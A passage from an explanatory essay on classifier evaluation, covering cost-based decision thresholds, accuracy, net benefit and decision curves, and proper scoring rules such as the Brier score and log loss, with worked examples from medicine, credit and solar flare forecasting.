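*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version for machine learning, in which correct labels can also have costs or benefits. C_FP then becomes the extra cost of a positive label over a negative one when the case is truly negative, and C_FN the extra cost of a negative label when it is truly positive. In one example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses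 it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x). This threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is almost certainly legitimate.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the cost model to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings, which Thompson and Brier took up in 1955. Protecting against bad weather costs C whatever the weather turns out to be, and bad weather without protection costs L. A false alarm wastes C, while a miss costs L − C more than protection would have, so the cost share is C/L.

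Correct labels are conventionally given a cost of zero, but Elkan warns that this can make the costs incoherent. A public dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would repay, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan argues that both kinds of refusal must have the same cost, because the bank keeps the same cash either way. A coherent version would keep the cost of 5 for a default, but give every refusal a cost of 0 and every repaid loan a gain of 1. Both versions still give a threshold of 1/6 on the probability of default, and they rank lending policies in the same order for a fixed set of applicants. The mistake matters when someone reads the totals as the bank's actual losses or compares them between different sets of applicants.

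The rule can also be applied in reverse, since any threshold t implies that one false negative is as bad as (1 − t)/t false positives. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 50% would treat the two as equally bad, and Vickers and colleagues doubt that many men would insist on it. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means that a missed malignancy is treated as being as bad as 19 unnecessarily extensive operations at the lowest threshold and 1.5 at the highest.

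Sometimes the threshold can be calculated from the effects of treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a drug that cuts the relative risk of a cardiac event by 10% but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. For a patient with risk p, the drug prevents 0.1p events on average and causes 0.01 side effects. If the event and the side effect are equally harmful, the drug is worth taking only if p is above 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would drop to 5%.

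Another way to build costs into a classifier is to change the training data and leave the threshold at 0.5. Elkan proves that this requires multiplying the number of negative training cases by c / (1 − c), so a cost share of 1/4 means keeping a third of them. But he argues that rebalancing has little effect on how standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

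### Accuracy as the equal-cost case

Only the ratio of the costs affects the decision, so we can rescale them to sum to one. A false positive then costs c and a false negative 1 − c, and the average cost per case at threshold t is

R(t, c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

When c = 1/2, both kinds of error have a weight of one half, and R is half the error rate. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − 2 × R(t, 1/2)

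This holds at any threshold, whether or not the model is calibrated. Accuracy always counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

Flores and colleagues use prostate cancer screening to show how odd it can be to assume equal error costs. A missed cancer may kill the patient, and unnecessary treatment may leave him with erectile dysfunction. In their cost model, treatment has the same side effect whether or not the patient has cancer, so the cost of a miss is the cost of death minus the cost of the side effect that treatment would have caused. A false alarm costs only the side effect. Setting the two costs equal implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

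Model A, the ten-case example, shows how accuracy and cost can diverge. Suppose a miss costs 3 and a false alarm costs 1:

| t | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 replaces a miss with a false alarm. Accuracy stays at 0.8, but the total cost falls from 4 to 2. Choosing a threshold by accuracy can also increase the total cost. Accuracy is higher at 0.65 than at 0.25, but the total cost is 3 instead of 2.

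The threshold with the lowest cost in the table is 0.35, although the rule gives 0.25. Only one case, with p = 0.3, lies between the two thresholds, and it happened to be negative. If Model A is calibrated, labeling such a case positive costs 0.7 on average and labeling it negative costs 0.9, so 0.25 would be the better choice for new cases.

### The threshold used for labels and the costs used for scoring

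R(t, c) has two inputs that people often confuse. The threshold t determines which label each case gets, while the cost share c determines how much each wrong label counts. Someone who knows that misses are worse than false alarms may lower the threshold to 0.1 and then report accuracy at that threshold. The labels now suit a problem in which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but accuracy still counts the two errors equally.

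Van Calster and colleagues' results for ADNEX show the consequences. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The original model's probabilities were too low for the women in the study, so the researchers recalibrated them, which pushed more women above 10%. The published rates imply these counts:

| ADNEX at t = 0.1 | Missed malignancies | False positives | Accuracy | Cost at 9 to 1 |
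|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 164 | 0.794 | 344 |
| Recalibrated | 7 | 269 | 0.691 | 332 |

The recalibrated model found 13 more malignant tumours but produced 105 more false positives. It therefore made 92 more errors overall, and accuracy fell by ten percentage points. But a 10% threshold assumes that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as a false positive. On that assumption, finding the 13 tumours is worth 117 false positives, so the recalibrated model is slightly better.

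Accuracy at a threshold of 0.1 can therefore reward bad probabilities. Suppose each patient in a group has a true probability of 0.3. A correct model labels them all positive at this threshold, so its expected accuracy is 30%. A model that understates their risk as 0.05 labels them all negative, and its expected accuracy is 70%. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper if wrong probabilities can have a better expected value than the true ones, as they do here. The journal version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), concludes that every classification measure it covers is improper unless the threshold is 0.5 or equals the prevalence.

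### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure that ties the two inputs together in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold at which a patient would choose treatment, treat it as a statement of how the patient weighs the two errors, and use the implied costs in the score. Net benefit at threshold t is

NB(t) = TP/n − FP/n × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is the share of cases that are true positives, minus t / (1 − t) times the share that are false positives, where t is the decision threshold. At t = 0.1 this factor is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. The highest possible value is the prevalence, which a model reaches when it classifies every case correctly.

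The formula has no term for false negatives, but it does count them, because every miss is one true positive fewer. Substituting FN/n = π − TP/n into the average cost gives

NB(c) = π − R(c, c) / (1 − c)

On a given dataset, a lower cost therefore always means a higher net benefit at the same c. At c = 1/2 the right-hand side becomes π − (1 − accuracy), or

NB(0.5) = accuracy − (1 − π)

The term 1 − π is the accuracy of labelling every case negative. Net benefit at 0.5 is therefore the improvement in accuracy over that strategy, and it ranks models in the same order as accuracy. For Model A it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the model's accuracy of 0.8 minus 0.6. At other thresholds, net benefit still measures improvement over labelling every case negative, but it weights false positives and false negatives unequally. At t = 0.25, Model A's net benefit is 0.4 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.33, out of a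 possible 0.40.

Users compare a model's net benefit with that of two strategies that need no model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, while the net benefit of treating everybody depends on the prevalence and the threshold. For ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.443 for the original model, 0.444 for the recalibrated one and 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The gain over treating everyone is equivalent to finding about 1.5 more malignant tumours per 100 women with no additional false positives.

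A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues drew one for 740 men who had a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. A model based on blood tests, age and a physical examination had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. They judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful throughout that range.

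Van Calster and colleagues also describe expected cost, for which the analyst fixes the error costs and then searches for the threshold that minimises R, whether or not the model's probabilities are calibrated. With a miss nine times as costly as a false alarm, the best threshold for ADNEX was 6% before recalibration and 15% after it, and the minimum cost was identical. Expected cost therefore suits someone who can adjust the threshold on local data. Net benefit is more informative if doctors will use the model's probabilities as given, because a miscalibrated model then leads them to worse decisions.

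### What conference papers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health). They extracted each paper's text and used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, to identify whether the paper involved a binary classifier and which metrics it reported. They then ran the papers that Haiku had identified as having a binary classifier through a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

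Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant ICML papers, 61.3% of those at FAccT and 33.6% of those at CHIL, where 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve. Proper scoring rules, which reward a model for reporting the true probabilities, were rare, but the figures for them are unclear. One passage gives less than 15% for the Brier score and less than 5% for log loss, while another gives less than 15% for proper scoring rules overall and less than 5% at ICML.

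The large differences in the use of accuracy are probably real, since human spot checks found that the model reported accuracy and the area under the curve well. But those checks covered only "a handful of papers" and found some ambiguous cases, such as a mean squared error that may have been a training loss rather than an evaluation metric. The count of proper scores is weaker evidence, because the prompt listed the Brier score and net benefit as metrics to look for, but the metric names permitted in the model's final answer included neither. A paper's use of the Brier score could have been recorded as "mse" or not at all.

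The survey also can't show how often accuracy was the wrong choice, because it did not record the error costs in each application, and a paper that reports accuracy may report other metrics too. Sonnet's answers suggested that the papers overwhelmingly concerned independent decisions, where labelling one case positive doesn't use up a place that another case needs. Flores and colleagues left this result out of their summary because the judgement required more complex reasoning.

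### When equal costs are a reasonable assumption

Accuracy suits problems in which neither error is worse, such as sorting photographs of cats and dogs, where the choice of positive class is arbitrary. The costs don't have to be exactly equal. For the calibrated model whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest average cost is c(1 − c)/2, and using a threshold of 0.5 adds (0.5 − c)²/2. If a miss costs one and a half times as much as a false alarm, c is 0.4 and the 0.5 threshold raises the average cost by only 4%. If a miss costs nine times as much, c is 0.1 and the average cost is 2.8 times the minimum.

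Accuracy is also safe for comparing models when the number of positive labels is fixed, for example by the number of intensive-care beds. If every model must pick exactly K patients from the same group, each additional true positive removes one false positive and one false negative. The model with the most true positives therefore has the highest accuracy and is best whatever the error costs. Flores and colleagues prove the corresponding result that net benefit and precision rank models identically when K is fixed.

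A harder case is research with no particular use, or with a use whose costs people can't agree on. *Decision curve analysis revisited* acknowledges that the ratio of costs is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and patients. Accuracy then looks like a neutral default that spares researchers from making value judgements for others. It is also easy to compute and understand.

Flores and colleagues reply that accuracy doesn't avoid the judgement, because it sets c to one half. They consider accuracy meaningful only if the costs are balanced, the prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-off, so a lack of agreement is a reason not to use it. They propose asking experts which costs are plausible and averaging the model's performance over that range. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* likewise recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable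 exchange rates.

The reply is convincing when people disagree only within a limited range. Flores and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, which some women take to prevent breast cancer. Different authorities recommend it at a predicted risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. These thresholds imply that a missed case is between 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. The ratios differ by almost a factor of two, but all are far from one to one.

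The reply is weaker for a benchmark that nobody intends to use for decisions, because there may be no experts to ask and no plausible range of costs to average over. Researchers can still report false positives and false negatives separately. If one model makes fewer errors of both kinds on the same cases, its labels are better whatever the two errors cost. If it makes fewer of one kind and more of the other, readers can apply their own costs, which they can't do with an accuracy figure alone.

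## Accuracy compared with the Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss use the predicted probabilities directly, so neither requires a threshold. They can therefore distinguish between models that assign the same labels and so have the same accuracy.

### Two scores for probabilities

Let yᵢ be 1 if case i is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to a positive outcome. Then

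Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The Brier score is a mean squared error. Only one of the two terms in the log loss is non-zero for any case, so log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, and a model that gave a probability of 1 to every outcome that occurred would score zero on each. A positive case with p = 0.9 adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and 0.105 to the log loss sum. A positive case with p = 0.4 adds 0.36 and 0.916, respectively. One case can add at most 1 to the Brier sum but any amount to the log loss sum. Model A, the ten-case example, has a Brier score of 0.105 and a log loss of 0.353.

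These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference point. Predicting 0.5 for every case gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Predicting the prevalence π for every case gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.24 for the ten cases but only 0.0099 if one case in a hundred is positive. A Brier score of 0.01 is therefore excellent on balanced data, but at a prevalence of 1% it is slightly worse than predicting the prevalence for every case. The scaled Brier score corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the score from predicting the prevalence. It is 0.56 for Model A, and Van Calster and colleagues report 0.47 for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX.

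A low Brier score guarantees high accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Every misclassified case has a predicted probability at least 0.5 away from the outcome, so its squared error is at least 0.25, and the error rate can't exceed four times the Brier score. A model with a Brier score of 0.01 must be at least 96% accurate. Accuracy constrains the other two metrics much less, since a model that is 80% accurate can have a Brier score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40 and an infinite log loss.

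### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes the benefit as an incentive for honest and careful forecasts, since a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain can't expect to gain by reporting a different probability.

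The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. If a case has a true probability q of being positive and the model reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second doesn't depend on p. The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome, which remains even when the forecaster knows q exactly, so a perfect forecaster doesn't score zero.

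The expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at p = q, which makes log loss strictly proper too.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) notes that the absolute error |p − y| is one of them. If the true probability is q, the expected error is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so a forecaster minimizes it by reporting 0 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above it, rather than q itself.

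### Three models with the same accuracy

Models B and C give the same labels as Model A in all ten cases. Where Model A's probability is above 0.5, Model B's is 0.55 and Model C's is 0.99. Where Model A's is below 0.5, Model B's is 0.45 and Model C's is 0.01.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.638 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.196 | 0.929 |

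Model A has the best Brier score and the best log loss. Model C has a better Brier score than Model B but a worse log loss.

The reason is how the two scores treat overconfidence. Let k be the probability a model gives to the class it predicts, which is always 0.55 for Model B and always 0.99 for Model C. Eight of the ten labels are right, so the Brier score is

0.8(1 − k)² + 0.2k² = 0.16 + (k − 0.8)²

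The Brier score is best when k is 0.8, which is how often the labels are right, and it depends only on how far k is from that value. Model C's k is 0.19 too high and Model B's is 0.25 too low, so Model C scores slightly better. Even a model with k = 1 would have a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than Model B's.

The log loss is −0.8 ln k − 0.2 ln(1 − k). It is also lowest at k = 0.8, but it rises without limit as k approaches 1. It passes Model B's 0.638 when k is about 0.95, and at k = 0.99 it is 0.929, which is worse than the log loss from giving every case a probability of 0.5. Model C's two wrong labels contribute 9.21 of its summed log loss of 9.29.

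Neither ranking is a mistake, because strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities have the best expected score. It doesn't determine the order of two models that are both wrong. The choice between the scores depends partly on how much errors in small probabilities matter. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a model reports 0.01%, the expected Brier score is only about 1% above its minimum, while the expected log loss is about 65% above its minimum. That error would probably matter to an insurer of rare disasters but not to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

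The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, rejected log loss because it treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". In Dimitriadis and colleagues' comparison of solar flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast has an infinite log loss, although its Brier score is better than that of a forecast from Trinity College Dublin. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, the statistician Frank Harrell instead considers log loss "in a sense the gold standard", because minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. He says that analysts more often use the Brier score because it is easier to interpret.

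### Is accuracy an improper score?

Whether accuracy is a proper scoring rule depends on the threshold. At t = 0.5, the true probabilities give the highest possible expected accuracy, as explained earlier, so accuracy is proper. But if the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.51 or 0.99 gives the same expected accuracy as reporting 0.7, so accuracy is not strictly proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues classify it this way, and Buja and colleagues call it a "non-strict" proper scoring rule.

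At any threshold other than 0.5, accuracy is improper. If t = 0.6 and a case has a true probability of 0.55, honestly reporting 0.55 leads to a negative label, which is right 45% of the time, while reporting 0.61 leads to a positive label, which is right 55% of the time.

This happens because the threshold doesn't match the costs, as described in the previous section. The honest report is best again when the errors are weighted by the costs that a threshold of 0.6 implies.

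Van Calster and colleagues show how large the effect can be in a simulation where they know every true probability. They drew 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people from a logistic model with a prevalence of 30%, and scored the true probabilities and ten distorted versions of them at a threshold of 0.1:

| | True probabilities | Distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at t = 0.1 | 0.408 | 0.737 |
| Brier score | 0.177 | 0.232 |
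| Log loss | 0.530 | 0.776 |

The distorted version in the table divides every true probability below 0.5 by ten and moves the others nine tenths of the way to 1. Everyone with a true probability below 0.5 therefore ends up below 0.05, and everyone else at 0.95 or above. Cutting the distorted probabilities at 0.1 gives the same labels as cutting the true ones at 0.5, the threshold that maximises accuracy. The true probabilities score better on both proper scores.

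The ADNEX data show the same conflict on a smaller scale. Recalibrating the model lowered its accuracy at a 10% threshold but improved its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118.

Recent texts still disagree about the terminology. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) lists accuracy as an example of a score that is not proper, but defines a proper score as one that only the true distribution can optimise, which is the usual definition of a strictly proper score. Valdenegro-Toro argues that a model can reach 100% accuracy without predicting the true probabilities. This shows that wrong probabilities can match the accuracy of the true ones, but not that they can exceed it.

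*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) calls accuracy proper but not strictly proper, which is right under the usual rule of predicting the most probable class. It wrongly says the same of F-measures such as F1. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with calibrated probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was zero. Reporting 0.51 instead of the calibrated 0.4 would have raised F1 to 0.51.

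Harrell's text used to call accuracy improper. It now says accuracy is "not a strictly proper scoring rule", although its title still contains "Improper".

### Harrell's simulation

Harrell argues against accuracy using a simulation of 400 people, 57% of whom have the event to be predicted. The true log-odds of the event are 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men. He fitted four logistic regressions, using age alone, sex alone, both, and neither, and labelled people positive if their predicted probability exceeded 0.5.

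The model with age alone had the highest accuracy, so adding sex lowered accuracy even though sex strongly affects the true probabilities. The model with neither variable labelled everyone positive and was 57.3% accurate, only slightly worse than the model with sex alone. The c statistic and the likelihood ratio chi-square, which measures how much a model improves the likelihood, showed that both age and sex were important.

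Harrell concludes that the wrong features with the wrong weights can optimise accuracy. That is true in this sample, but in the population such a model could at best tie for the highest accuracy. Classifying by the true probabilities at a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest possible expected accuracy, and a logistic regression on age and sex has the correct form, so its predictions would approach those probabilities with enough data. The reversal must come from the limited sample and the coefficients Harrell estimated from it.

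A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. With the true probabilities, women get a positive label from age 50 and men from about age 31. A model that uses only age has the same cutoff for both, at about 41 if half the people are men. The two sets of labels then differ only for women aged 41 to 50 and men aged 31 to 41. These people all have true probabilities between 0.41 and 0.59, so the more probable label is correct only about 55% of the time. If they make up a quarter of the sample, the true probabilities give about nine more correct labels than the age-only model on average, with a standard deviation of about ten. The age-only model would therefore have the higher accuracy in about 15% of samples, even without any error from estimating coefficients.

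By the same calculation, the age-only model would have the better log loss in only about 4% of samples. Log loss compares the models using everyone's outcome, while accuracy compares them using only the outcomes of people they label differently. The simulation is therefore a good argument that accuracy wastes information, but it doesn't show that accuracy at 0.5 is improper.

The comparison also favors the likelihood, because adding a variable to a logistic regression can never reduce the maximum likelihood on the data used for fitting. The larger model would have fit at least as well even if sex had been irrelevant, so only the size of the improvement is evidence that sex matters. A fairer comparison would measure both accuracy and log loss on new people.

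### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A single score doesn't show why a model did badly. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the average of any proper score into three parts by scoring three sets of probabilities on the same cases. The first set is the model's own, with average score S. The second is a recalibrated version, with score S_C. The third gives every case the observed prevalence, with score S_R. Then

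miscalibration = S − S_C

discrimination = S_R − S_C

uncertainty = S_R

and therefore S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Miscalibration is the part of the score that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated model improves on a constant forecast, so more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is the same for every model.

For the recalibration step they use isotonic regression, which replaces the model's probabilities with the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original probability rises. This is simple for Models B and C because each uses only two probabilities. Three of the four cases with the higher probability are positive, so these cases get 0.75. One of the six with the lower probability is positive, so these get 0.17. For the ten cases, uncertainty is 0.240 for the Brier score and 0.673 for log loss,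 and the other parts are:

| Model | Brier: miscalibration | Brier: discrimination | Log loss: miscalibration | Log loss: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.055 | 0.190 | 0.215 | 0.534 |
| B | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| C | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.434 | 0.178 |

Models B and C have the same discrimination because they divide the cases into the same two groups. They differ only in miscalibration, which is smaller for Model C by the Brier score but three times as large by log loss. The error rate at 0.5 can also be split into discrimination and miscalibration. By this measure, both models have zero miscalibration, because recalibration changes their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.17 but doesn't move any case across the threshold.

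Model A's Brier miscalibration is higher than Model C's because the sample is small. Isotonic regression gives Model A's five lowest cases a probability of 0 and its three highest a probability of 1, and there is no reason to expect those values to hold for new cases. This overfitting makes S_C too low, which inflates miscalibration and discrimination by the same amount and leaves the total score unchanged.

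The solar flare forecasts are a more realistic example. Four centres gave the probability of a flare of at least a certain strength on the following day, and Dimitriadis and colleagues scored them on data from 2016 and 2017:

| Forecast | Error rate | Brier score | Brier: miscalibration | Brier: discrimination | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.205 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
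| Royal Observatory (Belgium) | 0.263 | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
| Space Weather Agency (Korea) | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.275 | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |

The Korean and Dublin forecasts have almost the same error rate for different reasons. The Korean forecast is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, while the Dublin forecast discriminates about as well as the Belgian one but is badly calibrated. Recalibration would reduce the Dublin error rate from 27.5% to 23.3% on these data, but the Korean one only from 27.3% to 26.7%. The Korean forecasters would need better predictors to improve much further.

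For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues recommend assessing discrimination and calibration separately when validating a medical model. They consider the Brier score and log loss more convenient for comparing several models on the same data.

### When a better log loss leads to worse labels

Proper scores assess probabilities, but sometimes only the predicted label matters. Ahmadian and colleagues object that, in those cases, a prediction with the wrong label can score better than one with the right label. In their example, the second of three classes is the true one. One model gives the classes probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so it picks the right class. Another gives them 0.51, 0.49 and 0, so it picks the wrong one. The second model has the better Brier score, and also the better log loss (0.71 against 1.08) because it gave the true class a higher probability.

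With two classes, this can't happen on a single case, because a correct label always means the true class had a probability above 0.5. But it can happen on average. If Model A had given its positive case at 0.7 a probability of 0.49 instead, its accuracy would fall to 0.7, but its Brier score would be 0.122, still much better than Model B's.

Ahmadian and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong labels to the Brier score and log loss. A fixed penalty would keep either score strictly proper, because the error rate under argmax is proper, and the sum of a proper score and a strictly proper one is strictly proper. In their experiments, using the penalised scores to choose models led to higher F1, as one would expect, since F1 depends only on the labels.

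A more serious problem arises when a model can't represent the true probabilities. *Predicting Binary Outcomes* (Elliott and Lieli, 2010) compares two ways of fitting a model used only for decisions. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients with the best log loss on the training data. Elliott and Lieli's alternative, maximum utility, chooses the coefficients whose decisions would have had the highest utility on that data. When both kinds of error are equally bad and the model is linear, maximum utility reduces to Charles Manski's maximum score method, which maximises training accuracy.

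In their first simulation, the true log-odds are −0.5x + 0.2x³, with x spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5. The true probability crosses one half three times, at about −1.58, 0 and 1.58. A model whose log-odds are a straight line can cross it only once. They fitted each model to 75 cases, tested it on 5,000 new ones, and repeated this 500 times. The table shows each method's utility at a threshold of 0.5, as a share of what the true probabilities would achieve:

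| Log-odds in the model | Maximum likelihood | Maximum utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (wrong form) | 37.0% | 50.3% |
| Cubic (right form) | 73.1% | 67.1% |

When the model had the wrong form, maximum likelihood led to clearly worse decisions. It fits the probabilities over the whole range of x, and in a large sample its crossing point is at x = 0 because the problem is symmetric. With that crossing point, the labels are wrong more often than right for every x between −1.58 and 1.58. Moving it to 1.58 would make log loss worse but raise expected accuracy from 53.2% to 56.3%. Even the true probabilities reach only 59.4%, so the gap in the table between 37.0% and 50.3% corresponds to little more than one percentage point of accuracy.

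When the model had the right form, maximum likelihood did better, even though the test measured the quality of decisions. This fits the theory in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2016) that different scoring rules lead to the same result in large samples if the model is correct. In small samples, maximum likelihood has an advantage because it uses more of the information in the data. Maximum utility also overfitted more. On the training data, the cubic model fitted by maximum utility achieved 226% of the utility that the true probabilities would have achieved, compared with 139% when fitted by maximum likelihood.

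An analyst can't always tell which situation applies. A standard statistical test rejected the incorrect straight line in only about a third of the samples. In a second simulation, the threshold was 0.75 and no logistic model of the right form was available. The best maximum likelihood model achieved 60.1% of the attainable utility, and the best maximum utility model achieved 81.4%.

Changing the threshold is often simpler than abandoning log loss. With one predictor, x, and a straight line, changing the threshold can move the boundary between the labels to any value of x. Fitting by maximum likelihood and then tuning the threshold on held-out data could therefore recover most of the lost accuracy in the first simulation. This may not be enough with several predictors, because changing the threshold shifts the boundary without changing its direction.

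Buja and colleagues suggest another compromise, a proper score that gives more weight to errors near the intended decision threshold. They expect it to help most with linear models, which often can't fit the true probabilities everywhere. More flexible models have less to gain, because they can fit the probabilities near the threshold without fitting worse elsewhere.

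## Scoring a classifier over many thresholds at once

The Brier score and log loss need no threshold, but each is equivalent to testing a classifier at every threshold between 0 and 1 and taking a weighted average of the results. The two scores differ only in the weights. Accuracy is also such an average, with all the weight on a threshold of 0.5.

### Every proper score as a weighted average

To take such an average, we need a measure of performance at a single threshold. Let the threshold equal the cost share c, as it should for calibrated probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues charge 2c for each false positive and 2(1 − c) for each false negative, so the average charge per case is

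M(c) = 2c × FP/n + 2(1 − c) × FN/n

with both errors counted at threshold c. This is twice the average cost R(c, c) used earlier. The factor of 2 makes each error cost exactly 1 when c = 1/2, so M(1/2) is the error rate.

Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule has the form

score = ∫₀¹ w(c) × M(c) dc

where the weights w(c) are never negative. If they are positive at almost every threshold, the score is strictly proper. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper because its weight is zero everywhere except at 1/2.

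The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, with w(c) = 1. To see why, take one negative case with predicted probability p. At every threshold below p the case gets a positive label, which is wrong and costs 2c. At every threshold above p the label is right and costs nothing. The total is

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p²

which is the case's squared error. For a positive case the label is wrong at thresholds above p, and the integral of 2(1 − c) from p to 1 is (1 − p)². Averaging over all cases gives the Brier score.

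With these charges, log loss weights each threshold c by w(c) = 1/(2c(1 − c)). The weight is 2 at a threshold of 0.5, 5.6 at 0.1 and 50.5 at 0.01. For the same negative case, the weight times the charge is 1/(1 − c). Integrating this over c from 0 to p gives the case's log loss, −ln(1 − p).

A general formula gives the weights. If G(p) is the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true probability p, then the weight at c is −G″(c)/2, or half the downward curvature of G at c. For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p), which has the same curvature everywhere. For the error rate, G(p) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at 1/2, so all of its curvature is at that point. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) describes the representation as essentially a consequence of Taylor's theorem.

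The result took more than two decades to reach this form. Shuford, Albert and Massengill found the integral in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), while looking for a way to score students' answers so that a student could do best only by reporting honest probabilities. According to Flores and colleagues, Leonard Savage interpreted the variable c as a rate of exchange in 1971. Schervish then recognised in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that each value of c stands for a yes-or-no decision with its own ratio of costs.

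Flores and colleagues define regret as R(c, c), without the factor of 2. With this definition, the Brier score is twice the average regret over all cost shares, as the algebra in their appendix shows, although they state that the two are equal.

### The Murphy curve

A Murphy curve plots M(c) against c, and lower values are better. Its height at c = 1/2 is the error rate, and the area under it is the Brier score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) named the plot after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for weather forecasts in the 1970s.

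Models A, B and C, which give the same labels at a threshold of 0.5, have quite different curves:

| c | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Area (Brier score) | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.196 |

Model C's curve is flat from 0.01 to 0.99 because all its probabilities are 0.01 or 0.99, so its labels don't change between those thresholds. Model B's probabilities are all 0.45 or 0.55. At thresholds below 0.45, it labels every case positive, and its charge rises steadily with c until it is far above Model C's.

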